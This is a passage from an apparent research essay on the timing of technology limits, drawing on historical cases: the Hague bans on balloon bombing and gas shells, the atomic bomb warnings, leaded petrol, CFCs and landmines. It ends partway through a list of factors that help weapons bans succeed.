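At the Hague conference of 1899, Russia proposed a freeze on armies, navies and new kinds of weapon, and the great powers rejected nearly all of it. They refused to limit the guns, powder and explosives their forces relied on, but accepted, almost without debate, a ban on launching projectiles from balloons. William Crozier, an American army captain and delegate, told the other delegates that where they had declined to restrict a weapon, they had wanted to protect its effectiveness, even at the risk of more suffering.

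Nobody could steer an ordinary balloon. When Austria besieged Venice in 1849, its troops sent up paper balloons carrying explosives, and some drifted back and blew up over the Austrians, according to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026). Crozier argued that bombs from such balloons would hit people uninvolved in the fighting without helping the side that dropped them. But he expected the technology to improve, and a French general told the conference that better balloons might make bombing both practical and lawful. The delegates therefore limited the ban to five years.

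The ban on bombing from balloons ran from September 1900 to September 1905. Armies gave up nothing by accepting it, because none of them had a balloon that was useful for bombing. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, airships could be steered and aeroplanes had flown. France led the world in military aviation, Germany had a significant fleet of airships, and Russia was building one. When Belgium proposed renewing the ban, the British delegate Lord Reay supported it, saying that armies had enough room to fight on land and sea and that it would be better to leave the air free. According to *The Peace Convention*, a news report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, thirty powers backed Belgium, five voted against, including France and Russia, and nine abstained. Germany would support the ban only if everyone else agreed.

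Of the 44 states, 27 adopted the renewal, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out. Under a clause carried over from 1899, the ban lapsed in any war once a state outside it joined the fighting, so a war that drew in France or Germany would free everyone to bomb. The new ban was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force. As the Lieber Institute recounts, the American War Department announced in May 1942 that the ban "is not binding and will not be observed".

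In November 1911 an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya, in the first successful bombing raid from an aeroplane. Italy had not joined the renewed ban on aerial bombing. About a month into the First World War, a German airship attacked Liège in Belgium, missing its target and killing nine civilians. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count 78 German airship and aeroplane raids on Britain during the war, which killed about 1,400 people.

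Evidence of the harm done by German air raids on London in the First World War helped people who wanted bombers as well as people who wanted to limit them. Collingridge's dilemma implies only the second effect. The raids did little military damage but frightened Londoners badly, and Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that the effect of bombing on morale was twenty times its material effect. Britain invested heavily in long-range bombers, partly because its leaders expected terrified civilians to force their governments to make peace. Evidence of civilian suffering could not settle the argument against bombers, because that suffering was how they were supposed to work.

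Attempts at control continued between the wars. In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules that prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians. The rules also told airmen not to attack a military target if they could not hit it without bombing the surrounding population indiscriminately, but near the front line attackers could weigh the danger to civilians against the target's importance. No government adopted the rules. At the League of Nations' disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed abolishing bombers. Some delegates doubted that this would help, because a country could turn its airliners into bombers. Britain wanted to ban bombing except for policing "outlying regions", much as it had kept explosive bullets for its colonial wars. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference produced no treaty.

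There were no airliners in 1899, so the airliner objection would have made no sense then. Delay had made a ban harder to design as well as harder to accept. This supports acting early, but the governments of 1899 did act early, and they added an expiry date because they expected the weapon to become useful. The expiry date let every government escape the ban by doing nothing. A permanent ban would probably not have kept France out of the air, since any state could leave with a year's notice. But France would have had to renounce the rule publicly, and Britain's retreat over the dum-dum bullet shows that such embarrassment can matter.

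### Gas shells

The same conference banned "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Mahan, the American delegate, objected that there was no proof gas was cruel. He also wrote that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel, and that it was illogical to spare soldiers from gas while allowing navies to drown hundreds of sailors by sinking a ship at midnight. Since nobody had a gas shell in practical use, he thought the delegates would be voting in ignorance. The United States refused to sign. Britain also held back until August 1907, when it accepted the ban in the same note as the ban on expanding bullets, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907).

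By 1914 Britain, France, Germany and Russia had promised not to use gas shells. France tried tear gas grenades that August, but the gas dispersed in the open and had no effect. In October Germany fired 3,000 projectiles containing a chemical irritant at British troops, again without effect. On 31 January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians in Poland, but the chemical liquefied in the cold.

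The first successful large-scale gas attack took place on 22 April 1915 near Ypres in Belgium. German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry about 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured some 6,000 French troops. Six days later Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, reminded the House of Lords that Germany had signed the declaration, according to *Asphyxiating Gases*, another report in Papers Past. Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles and that it had used canisters. That was true at Ypres, but Germany had fired gas shells earlier. Within months Britain was releasing chlorine too, and soon both sides were firing gas from artillery. By the end of the war the armies had 21 toxic agents and had fired them in 66 million shells.

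Scharre and Lamberth attribute the breach to the generals' ignorance of what gas could do. Both sides had expected a short war, and by the spring of 1915 they were desperate to break the stalemate. Nobody had properly tested gas in battle, so it might have been the way to do it. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, and American newspaper reports of a French gas shell, which later proved false, may have added to that fear. The ignorance Mahan had complained of therefore weakened the ban in a way he had not mentioned, because a government in trouble had reason to try an untested weapon that might prove decisive.

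The use of gas in the First World War did not settle whether it was cruel, either. Wilfred Owen's poem "Dulce et Decorum Est", about a soldier choking on gas, became one of the best-known accounts of the war. But The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons, describes how defenders of gas used casualty figures to argue that it was humane. Britain listed 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed, of whom at most 6,062, or 3.3 per cent, died. A 1935 American article put the death rate at two per cent for gas casualties and 24 per cent for men hit by bullets or shrapnel.

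### Did the failed rules help later law?

Supporters of early law reply that both bans gave later negotiators principles and wording to use. This is persuasive for gas, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war again. Every major power had chemical weapons in the Second World War, but they hardly used them against each other on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth call the protocol a helpful point of agreement, but think it mattered more that governments knew by then that gas would bring retaliation without winning the war.

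Bombing is a harder test, though the early rules had some influence. France defended its first large-scale bombing of German factories, in 1915, by saying that they made poison gas, which suggests that it felt a need to justify the raid. The League of Nations cited the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China, and in 1938 it unanimously passed a resolution declaring the deliberate bombing of civilians illegal. A Tokyo court ruled in 1963 that the 1923 rules had been part of customary law when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1977 states finally agreed on formal rules for air attacks on land targets, in a protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

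The early law on bombing gave civilians little protection in the Second World War. In September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the European governments not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, but Germany then bombed Warsaw. Germany pointed out that the 1907 rules on land warfare protected only "undefended" towns and that Warsaw had defences. The rule covered air attack because France, during the dispute over balloons, had proposed extending the existing protection of undefended towns to attack "by any means whatsoever", as an alternative to a special ban on bombing from the air. This was the part of the early law that the air powers accepted, and it later gave Germany an excuse for bombing Warsaw.

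Hitler was more cautious with Britain than with Poland, and for nearly a year he forbade deliberate attacks on British cities. Fear of reprisals explains his restraint better than the law does, because Britain was far more able than Poland to bomb Germany in return. His restraint ended after 24 August 1940, when German bombers got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, and Germany began the Blitz. The bombing of cities killed hundreds of thousands of civilians before the war ended.

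A total ban on dropping bombs would have been easier to follow, because any bomb would have been a violation. Scharre and Lamberth think the "no gas" rule held partly because it was this simple, whereas rules that allowed some bombing depended on questions of degree. Governments had a simple ban on bombing from the air in 1899, but that was the part they let lapse. The early work on bombing did give later lawyers something to build on, but this took 78 years, and the destruction of the Second World War might have produced the 1977 rules anyway. The link from the ban on explosive bullets to the ban on expanding bullets is much stronger evidence for making law early.

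### Szilard and the atomic bomb

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then a refugee in London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, those could break up two more atoms, and so on. Eighty doublings would reach every atom in about half a kilogram of uranium in a tiny fraction of a second. Szilard patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not yet know which element, if any, would work.

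In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium. They published the result in January 1939, and laboratories around the world repeated it within weeks. Physicists still did not know whether each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to continue the reaction. In February Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and asked him not to publish the answer if he found it. Szilard also persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University, to delay his papers.

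Joliot-Curie refused Szilard's request to withhold fission results. His team published in March 1939 that fission released neutrons, and in April it estimated that each fission released about 3.5. The true figure is nearer 2.5, but either is high enough to make a chain reaction possible. Szilard's group then published too. The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 later held for months, but Szilard was asking competitors to give up credit for a major discovery, and one refusal made everyone else's silence pointless.

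Governments noticed the April paper. That month two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, told the German War Office that uranium might yield an explosive far more powerful than any in use, and that the first country to have it would gain an unsurpassable advantage. By September the German army had taken charge of uranium research.

Szilard then turned to the American government. With help from two other Hungarian physicists, he drafted a letter to Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, a month before war began in Europe. The letter warned that "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. It asked Roosevelt to keep in touch with the physicists and speed up their experiments. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026),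 an essay in Technology and Society, calls the letter "the mother of all warnings" about an emerging technology. It argues that such warnings can set off a race, because people conclude that the only defence against a revolutionary weapon is to get it first.

The letter was an odd warning because it did not ask for a limit. Szilard had sought one in February, when he asked physicists to keep their work secret, but he failed. Six months later he cited the same danger as a reason to go faster. The case is still evidence about warnings, even if one attributes the race to lobbying. Those who give a warning cannot choose what a government does with it, and even if Szilard had asked Roosevelt only to help keep the research secret, he would have had to explain what the research was.

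Einstein's letter had little immediate effect. Roosevelt received it in October and set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for materials. The work went slowly for most of the next two years, partly because many physicists thought a bomb would need tons of uranium. The letter had suggested that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel by ship.

Two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, changed that view in March 1940. They calculated that a bomb made only of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, might need just a kilogram. A bare sphere actually needs around 50 kilograms, but even that would fit in an aircraft. They warned the British government in a secret memorandum that no shelter would withstand the explosion and that radiation would kill people long afterwards. They thought the likely civilian deaths might make the bomb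 unsuitable for Britain to use. But they urged Britain to start work on one, because Germany might be doing the same and they saw no defence except the threat to retaliate with the same weapon.

A British committee reported in July 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, perhaps by the end of 1943. Its findings revived the American effort. Roosevelt approved a larger programme that October, and in 1942 the army took over what became the Manhattan Project. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

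### How much did the warnings speed the work?

Without Szilard, someone else would almost certainly have proposed a bomb. Physicists published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, and Germany's programme began before Roosevelt received Einstein's letter. With a world war under way, at least one government was likely to fund the research. The letter by itself probably made little difference to when the bomb was built.

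There is a stronger case that the Frisch–Peierls memorandum sped development. It supplied a number that made the bomb look usable in the current war, and it started the British work that led to the decision to build the bomb in America. Without the memorandum, the United States might have reached the same conclusion a year or so later, and the war with Japan could have ended before the bomb was ready. This is a guess about whether anyone would have used the bomb in 1945, not about whether anyone would ever have built it.

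The German bomb programme also turned out to be much weaker than the physicists had feared. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research, which continued on a modest scale. Allied investigators found evidence of this in captured papers in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, because he had joined it only to deter a German bomb. Hardly anyone followed him. The project had plants, staff and a new possible target in Japan, so it could continue without the German threat that had prompted it.

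Some scientists tried to prevent a nuclear arms race before the bomb was used. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met both Winston Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. They rejected the idea and agreed to have Bohr watched in case he leaked information. On 11 June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, completed what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent one. They predicted that America's lead would last only a few years, and recommended that the United States first show the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

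Ten days earlier, a committee advising President Harry Truman had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. On 16 June its scientific advisers, who included Fermi, reported that they could not suggest a demonstration likely to end the war. The United States tested the first bomb a month later and bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, roughly when the Franck group had expected.

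Franck and his colleagues issued their warning before anyone had used an atomic bomb, but it was late in every other respect. The government had already spent most of the money and built plants that were useless for almost anything else, and the military had chosen targets. When a state pays to develop a weapon, the period when limits are easy to impose can end long before the weapon is first used. For the atomic bomb, that period lasted from the discovery of fission to about 1941, and during those years the physicists who best understood the danger were urging governments to build the bomb.

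### When a warning advertises

The nuclear case suggests that an early warning can backfire when a state learns from it that a technology offers a decisive advantage, and that state has a rival who might get there first. The warning can then speed up development and end the early period it needs in order to work. The people best placed to give such a warning could often build the technology themselves, and they may decide that they should, as some founders of AI companies later did.

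Warnings can also draw the attention of non-state groups to a dangerous technology. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a close ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote in a memo that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda's efforts to produce them came to little.

One remedy is to keep the warning private, which partly worked for the physicists once war gave them a reason to cooperate. In 1940 Szilard and Fermi withheld their finding that pure graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many of them, as a reactor requires. German researchers tested graphite that was probably impure, ruled graphite out and relied on scarce heavy water instead. But secrecy can also give information away. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals, guessed the reason and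 wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Soviet spies had already passed on the British findings, so his letter was not the only prompt.

Most of the technologies that people successfully limited early did not meet this condition. Blinding lasers offered little military advantage, and the biologists who paused their work on recombinant DNA were not asking a government at war to give up a weapon. A mirror bacterium that spread as scientists fear would also harm the country that released it, so a government has much less reason to want to build one first.

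## The case that limits come after harm is visible

Szilard, Franck and the delegates at The Hague were arguing about harm that nobody had seen yet. Many other limits came after a technology had spread and people had seen the damage it did. Governments then restricted it despite the industry that had grown up around it.

An official who limits a technology because of a forecast imposes a definite burden to prevent a harm that may never come. If the limit works, nobody will see what it prevented. After visible damage, the same official is in a stronger position, because there are victims to name and voters asking why the government has done nothing. If this advantage outweighs the added burden of limiting an entrenched technology, a late warning will work better than an early one.

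### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, chemists at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too soon. The amount needed for a gallon cost a penny. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

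Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from leaded petrol would hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the chairman of General Motors whether anyone had considered the effect on public health. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, replied that the company had given the question serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken" (quoted in Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

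In late October 1924, men who made the lead additive for petrol at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate. Some became so violent that they left in straitjackets. Five died within days, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six workers had already died at two other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol, a product less than two years old, so visible harm led quickly to limits.

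The limits did not last. In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington, where Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Collingridge described the same dilemma 55 years later. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on lead poisoning, said that officials might control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country.

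The companies blamed the deaths on careless workers and falsely claimed that only their additive could prevent engine knock. Kovarik shows that petrol containing 10 to 20 per cent ethyl alcohol resisted knocking just as well, and that two dozen other countries used such blends. Midgley himself had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a blend with 30 per cent alcohol.

The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months the committee studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, so long as regulations controlled its use. It also warned that much wider use might create dangers its short study could not detect, and urged the government to continue the research, but the government never did. The Public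 Health Service suggested a maximum amount of lead per gallon, Ethyl agreed to it, and the pressure for binding rules disappeared.

Visible harm makes a warning more effective only if the warning is about that harm. The deaths at Bayway had shown what the concentrated additive did to the men who made it, but not what exhaust fumes would do to a child living beside a road. The companies could therefore concede the first danger while denying the second.

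### Kehoe's forty years

For the next four decades, most of the evidence on leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director and the toxicologist behind Collingridge's "Kehoe" problem. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors gave $130,000 to start his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead was naturally present in the body and could not be very harmful. Critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated. He then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City, found lead in their bodies, food and utensils, and took this as confirmation.

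Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed lead, that the body could cope with it, and that the public was far below the threshold at which it did harm. His research put that threshold at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. American health officials now follow up any child with more than 3.5.

By the mid-1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained Ethyl's additive. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising the additive, on the ground that it was entirely safe. Scientists who wanted to repeat the warnings of 1925 had little new evidence, because hardly anyone outside the industry was collecting any.

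Clair Patterson, a geochemist, was trying to measure the age of the Earth when he kept finding stray lead in his samples, which he traced to human activity. In a 1965 paper, he argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones, and that people were carrying far more lead than their ancestors had. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research contracts, but further work on polar ice and ocean sediments supported his argument.

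Even so, another technology, the catalytic converter, was the main reason lead was removed from American petrol. By the 1960s people could see and smell the smog that cars produced, and the Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhausts. General Motors decided to fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so it now had a reason to get rid of the additive. It no longer earned anything from lead, because it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

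The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a separate health rule, in case someone invented a converter that could tolerate lead. In December 1973 it ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, but an appeal court upheld the rule in 1976, holding that the law allowed regulators to act before anyone had proved the harm. Herbert Needleman's influential study linking lead in children's milk teeth to lower intelligence appeared in 1979, so the strongest evidence of harm to children came after the decision to limit lead.

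The phase-down itself then provided more evidence. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Leaded petrol was mostly gone from the American market by 1986 and was banned in 1996, according to KFF Health News' *Exposure To Lead In Gas As Kids Dulled IQ* (2022). UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used it in 2002. The last, Algeria, stopped selling it in July 2021, 98 years after the first sales.

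*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost 5.9 points on average, or nearly 25 million in total for each birth year, which roughly indicates the harm from a year's delay at the worst time. The estimate covers lead from all sources, although petrol was the main one from the 1940s to the late 1980s. It is less certain for the years before 1976, because the researchers had to infer blood lead levels from the amount of leaded petrol Americans used.

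### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at General Motors in the 1920s. They were cheap, nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. By the mid-1970s manufacturers were also using them in aerosol cans, in foam insulation and to clean electronic parts. DuPont, the largest producer, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports DuPont's claim that industries connected with CFCs added more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. DuPont was fighting regulation at the time, so it had good reason to choose a high figure.

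In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, published a paper arguing that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. A chlorine atom breaks up a molecule of ozone and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can break up many more. The ozone layer blocks much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation, which would otherwise harm people and other life.

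Companies and governments began acting on the warning almost at once, before anyone had detected any loss of ozone. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 the federal government banned nearly all of them. A forecast had led to a national limit on a mature product within four years, which is evidence against the view that governments wait for visible harm. Aerosol makers could switch to other propellants fairly easily, which helped.

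In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the limits to other uses, such as refrigeration, but this was harder because replacements were expensive or toxic. Reports by the National Academy of Sciences had once predicted a loss of about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but new ones in 1982 and 1983 lowered the forecast to 2 to 4 per cent. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and public concern had faded. According to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont had spent some $70 million looking for substitutes, but it gave up because customers would not pay more while CFCs remained legal. By the mid-1980s growth in other uses of CFCs had more than offset the drop in aerosol use.

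In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring. Models had predicted only a slow decline. Scientists still disagreed about whether industrial chlorine was the cause, so the discovery did not prove Molina and Rowland right. But the "ozone hole" was a frightening image anyone could understand, and Maxwell and Briscoe think it broke the political stalemate before the scientific argument was settled.

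DuPont publicly backed an international limit in September 1986. Its own scientists had calculated that growing production would seriously deplete the ozone layer, and its managers expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing. The company also had commercial reasons. American producers had lost about a fifth of the world market and been left with idle plants because of the aerosol ban, which European governments had not copied, and CFCs had not been very profitable since. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Refrigerator manufacturers could absorb the increase because the refrigerant was a small part of a refrigerator's price. But there would be a market for substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs, which were cheaper. A Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*, quotes the head of the company's CFC division on the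 "tremendous" market that would open up once regulation removed most of the $3 billion in worldwide CFC sales.

In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The following March DuPont decided to stop making CFCs altogether, although replacements for some of the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. In November 1992 governments brought the end of production in industrial countries forward to 1 January 1996.

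Falkner argues that companies largely set the pace of these revisions. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they could demand only what the chemical firms and their customers said was feasible. But the firms preferred chemicals closely related to CFCs. Some of these substitutes still damaged the ozone layer a little, and others added to global warming.

### Landmines

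An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or trips a wire, and it can stay active for decades after a war. Armies had used these mines in enormous numbers since the Second World War, and in the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that they killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, mostly civilians.

Governments first tried milder rules for landmines. A 1980 protocol restricted how armies could lay them, and governments tightened it in 1996 without banning the weapon. By then an alliance of charities and aid groups was campaigning for a total ban, and photographs of children who had lost legs were appearing around the world. The campaign did not face the lack of urgency that had delayed the ban on blinding lasers. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing government to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty.

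The treaty that 122 states signed there bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Although these mines had been in ordinary use for half a century, more than 160 states eventually joined the treaty, and they have destroyed over 55 million mines.

Many of the countries with the largest armies stayed out of the ban on anti-personnel mines, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas. The United States had asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, where it relied on mines to slow an invasion from the north, but the other governments refused. The resulting rule was stricter than the one negotiated for lasers, but the states that would have given up the most did not join. Many of the members gave up little. A study for the Red Cross had examined 26 conflicts and found none in which anti-personnel mines did much to decide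 the outcome.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed that calculation for its neighbours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine, also a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty makes no provision for this. Mines were as cruel as they had been in 1997 and the evidence of what they do to civilians was stronger, but the five countries that left feared an invasion and thought mines would help them resist it.

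### Why the late limits succeeded

Visible harm mattered in all three cases, but it seldom served as proof of the danger. Smog led to catalytic converters, which made lead a problem for car makers, and the ozone hole revived a stalled proposal even though nobody could yet explain the hole. The harm people could see gave politicians a reason to reconsider limits, and their decision then depended on what a limit would cost.

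That cost had fallen by the time governments acted. General Motors wanted unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters, and DuPont could make more money from substitutes for CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the CFC case as a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and the phrase fits leaded petrol fairly well too. No manufacturer played this part in the campaign against landmines, but many armies had concluded that they could manage without them.

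The poisoning at Minamata in Japan shows that a government may fail to limit obvious harm when a limit is expensive. In 1956 officials identified a severe disease of the nervous system among people who ate fish from Minamata Bay, and investigators attributed it to waste from a factory owned by Chisso, a large chemical company. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the government put industrial growth first and neither stopped the pollution nor banned the fish. The government accepted that mercury from the factory was to blame only in 1968, when Chisso had already stopped using the process that produced it. By 2011 Japan had officially recognised 2,273 patients.

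An early warning that seems to fail can also help a later one succeed. DuPont knew in 1986 that substitutes for CFCs were possible because the alarm of 1974 had pushed it to look for them. The early warnings about lead helped later campaigners much less. Kovarik found that lawyers arguing over leaded petrol in the 1970s had never heard of the debate of the 1920s, and that engineers had forgotten many of the alternatives. The later campaign against CFCs could therefore build on an earlier one, while Patterson and Needleman almost had to start again on lead.

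### Harm that nobody can undo

The most serious objection to relying on visible harm is that late control requires nature to be "sufficiently forgiving", as Parson puts it in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. The three late successes meet this condition to very different degrees.

The ozone layer comes closest. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) notes that scientists documented its recovery about thirty years after DuPont gave up CFCs. But nobody who chose to wait knew that the layer would recover. The models failed to predict the hole, and they could have been wrong about how much damage was reversible.

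Lead pollution was far more reversible than the injury it caused. Children's blood lead fell soon after refiners removed lead from petrol, but most of the harm it does to a developing brain is permanent. McFarland and colleagues expect that Americans alive in 2030 will still have a combined loss of about 709 million IQ points, a total that will shrink mainly as people who grew up with leaded petrol die.

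Asbestos is worse in this respect, because the cancers it causes usually appear decades after a person breathes in the fibres. By the time the deaths are visible, many more people have already inhaled a fatal amount, and a ban comes too late to help them. The first *Late lessons* report, published in 2001, put the deaths from one such cancer, mesothelioma, in the hundreds of thousands, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The report also covered fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland that collapsed from overfishing. The visible harm there was the loss of the fish, which a limit should have prevented.

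Supporters of waiting can reply that small accidents often come before large ones. Airlines and regulators study near misses, and flying has become extremely safe even though nobody could have predicted every danger. Parson makes a similar point about nuclear power, where operators have learned something from minor failures about how to prevent major ones.

Learning from small failures works only when they resemble the large ones and people survive to study them. Parson's hardest example is the fear that collisions in new particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this impossible or extremely unlikely, and the experiments went ahead safely. But if the fear had been correct, there would have been no smaller accident to learn from and nobody left to impose a limit. He suggests that where waiting could bring serious harm, governments may have to restrict a technology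 before they know exactly what to restrict, then loosen or tighten the rules as they learn more.

### False alarms

Governments that act sooner risk restricting harmless things. The European Environment Agency examined 88 cases in which critics claimed this had happened, and agreed in only four: American measures against swine flu in 1976, and restrictions connected with the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. In most of the others, it found that the risk was real, that scientists had not settled the question, or that governments had never regulated. The harm from the four mistakes was mainly economic, although the swine flu response also led to some deaths.

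The agency concludes that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precautions. A critique published by Cambridge Network objects that the agency's definition of a false alarm keeps the count low. A warning counts only if a government acted on it and scientists are now highly confident that the risk was small, so a baseless warning that everyone ignored is excluded.

This criticism is fair, and it limits what we can conclude from the figure. The 88 cases were complaints about excessive regulation, and nobody has a list of all the warnings that governments rightly ignored, so four out of 88 is not the proportion of warnings that turn out to be wrong. The agency's other case studies cannot supply that proportion either, because most of them are about warnings that proved correct. They show how much harm waiting can do when a warning is right.

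The comparison also depends on how easily each mistake can be corrected. Suppose American officials had banned leaded petrol indefinitely in 1925 and it had turned out to be harmless. Motorists would have had to use alcohol blends or other fuels, perhaps at a higher price, until someone showed that lead was safe and the government lifted the ban.

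## The case that the kind of technology matters more than timing

The 1899 Hague conference banned expanding bullets, gas shells and bombing from balloons. Scharre and Lamberth point out that only the ban on bullets kept its weapon off the battlefield. Expanding bullets were also the only one of the three already in production for an army, so if timing decided whether bans worked, they should have been the hardest to ban.

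Several scholars think the outcome depended on the military value of what governments were giving up, meaning how much a weapon adds that a state cannot get in another way. M. W. Royse, who in the 1920s studied the Hague bans, concluded that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely states are to restrict it. On this view, early limits seem to work when they cover weapons that would never have been worth much, and late limits seem difficult when armies have found that they need the weapons.

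### Three accounts of why weapons bans succeed

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) reviews attempts to regulate weapons from poison to the atomic bomb and identifies six properties that affect whether states accept limits.

He puts effectiveness first. A weapon can be effective because it reaches enemies nothing else can, or because it wins wars. Burning liquid, for example, gets into bunkers and trenches. States have restricted its use near civilians but have never banned it against soldiers, despite the suffering it causes.

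Three of his other properties concern how people react to a weapon. States readily ban weapons that cause wounds ordinary medicine cannot treat, such as those that leave fragments X-rays cannot detect. Public disgust also makes a ban more likely, and campaigners can build it over years, as they did with landmines. The powerful often try to ban weapons that threaten the existing order, but they nearly always fail. For example, a church council condemned the crossbow in 1139, but it was in widespread use by the end of the century.

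The remaining two properties, novelty and deployment, concern timing. The record on novelty is mixed, because states accepted early rules on gas and bombing but resisted early rules on submarines and nuclear weapons. Deployment means how far armed forces have acquired a weapon and built it into their operations. Watts finds that weapons not yet deployed are "somewhat tolerant" of regulation. Widely deployed weapons resist prohibition for long periods but are "by no means prohibition proof", and states will sometimes accept rules on their use.

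Watts calls the link between deployment and regulation tenuous, because states are unlikely to build a weapon that plainly breaks the laws of war. The same objectionable features may therefore keep a weapon out of service and later lead to a ban. In that case, the ban's early timing does not explain why the weapon was banned.

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, lists eight factors that seem to help a ban:

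- the weapon causes needless suffering
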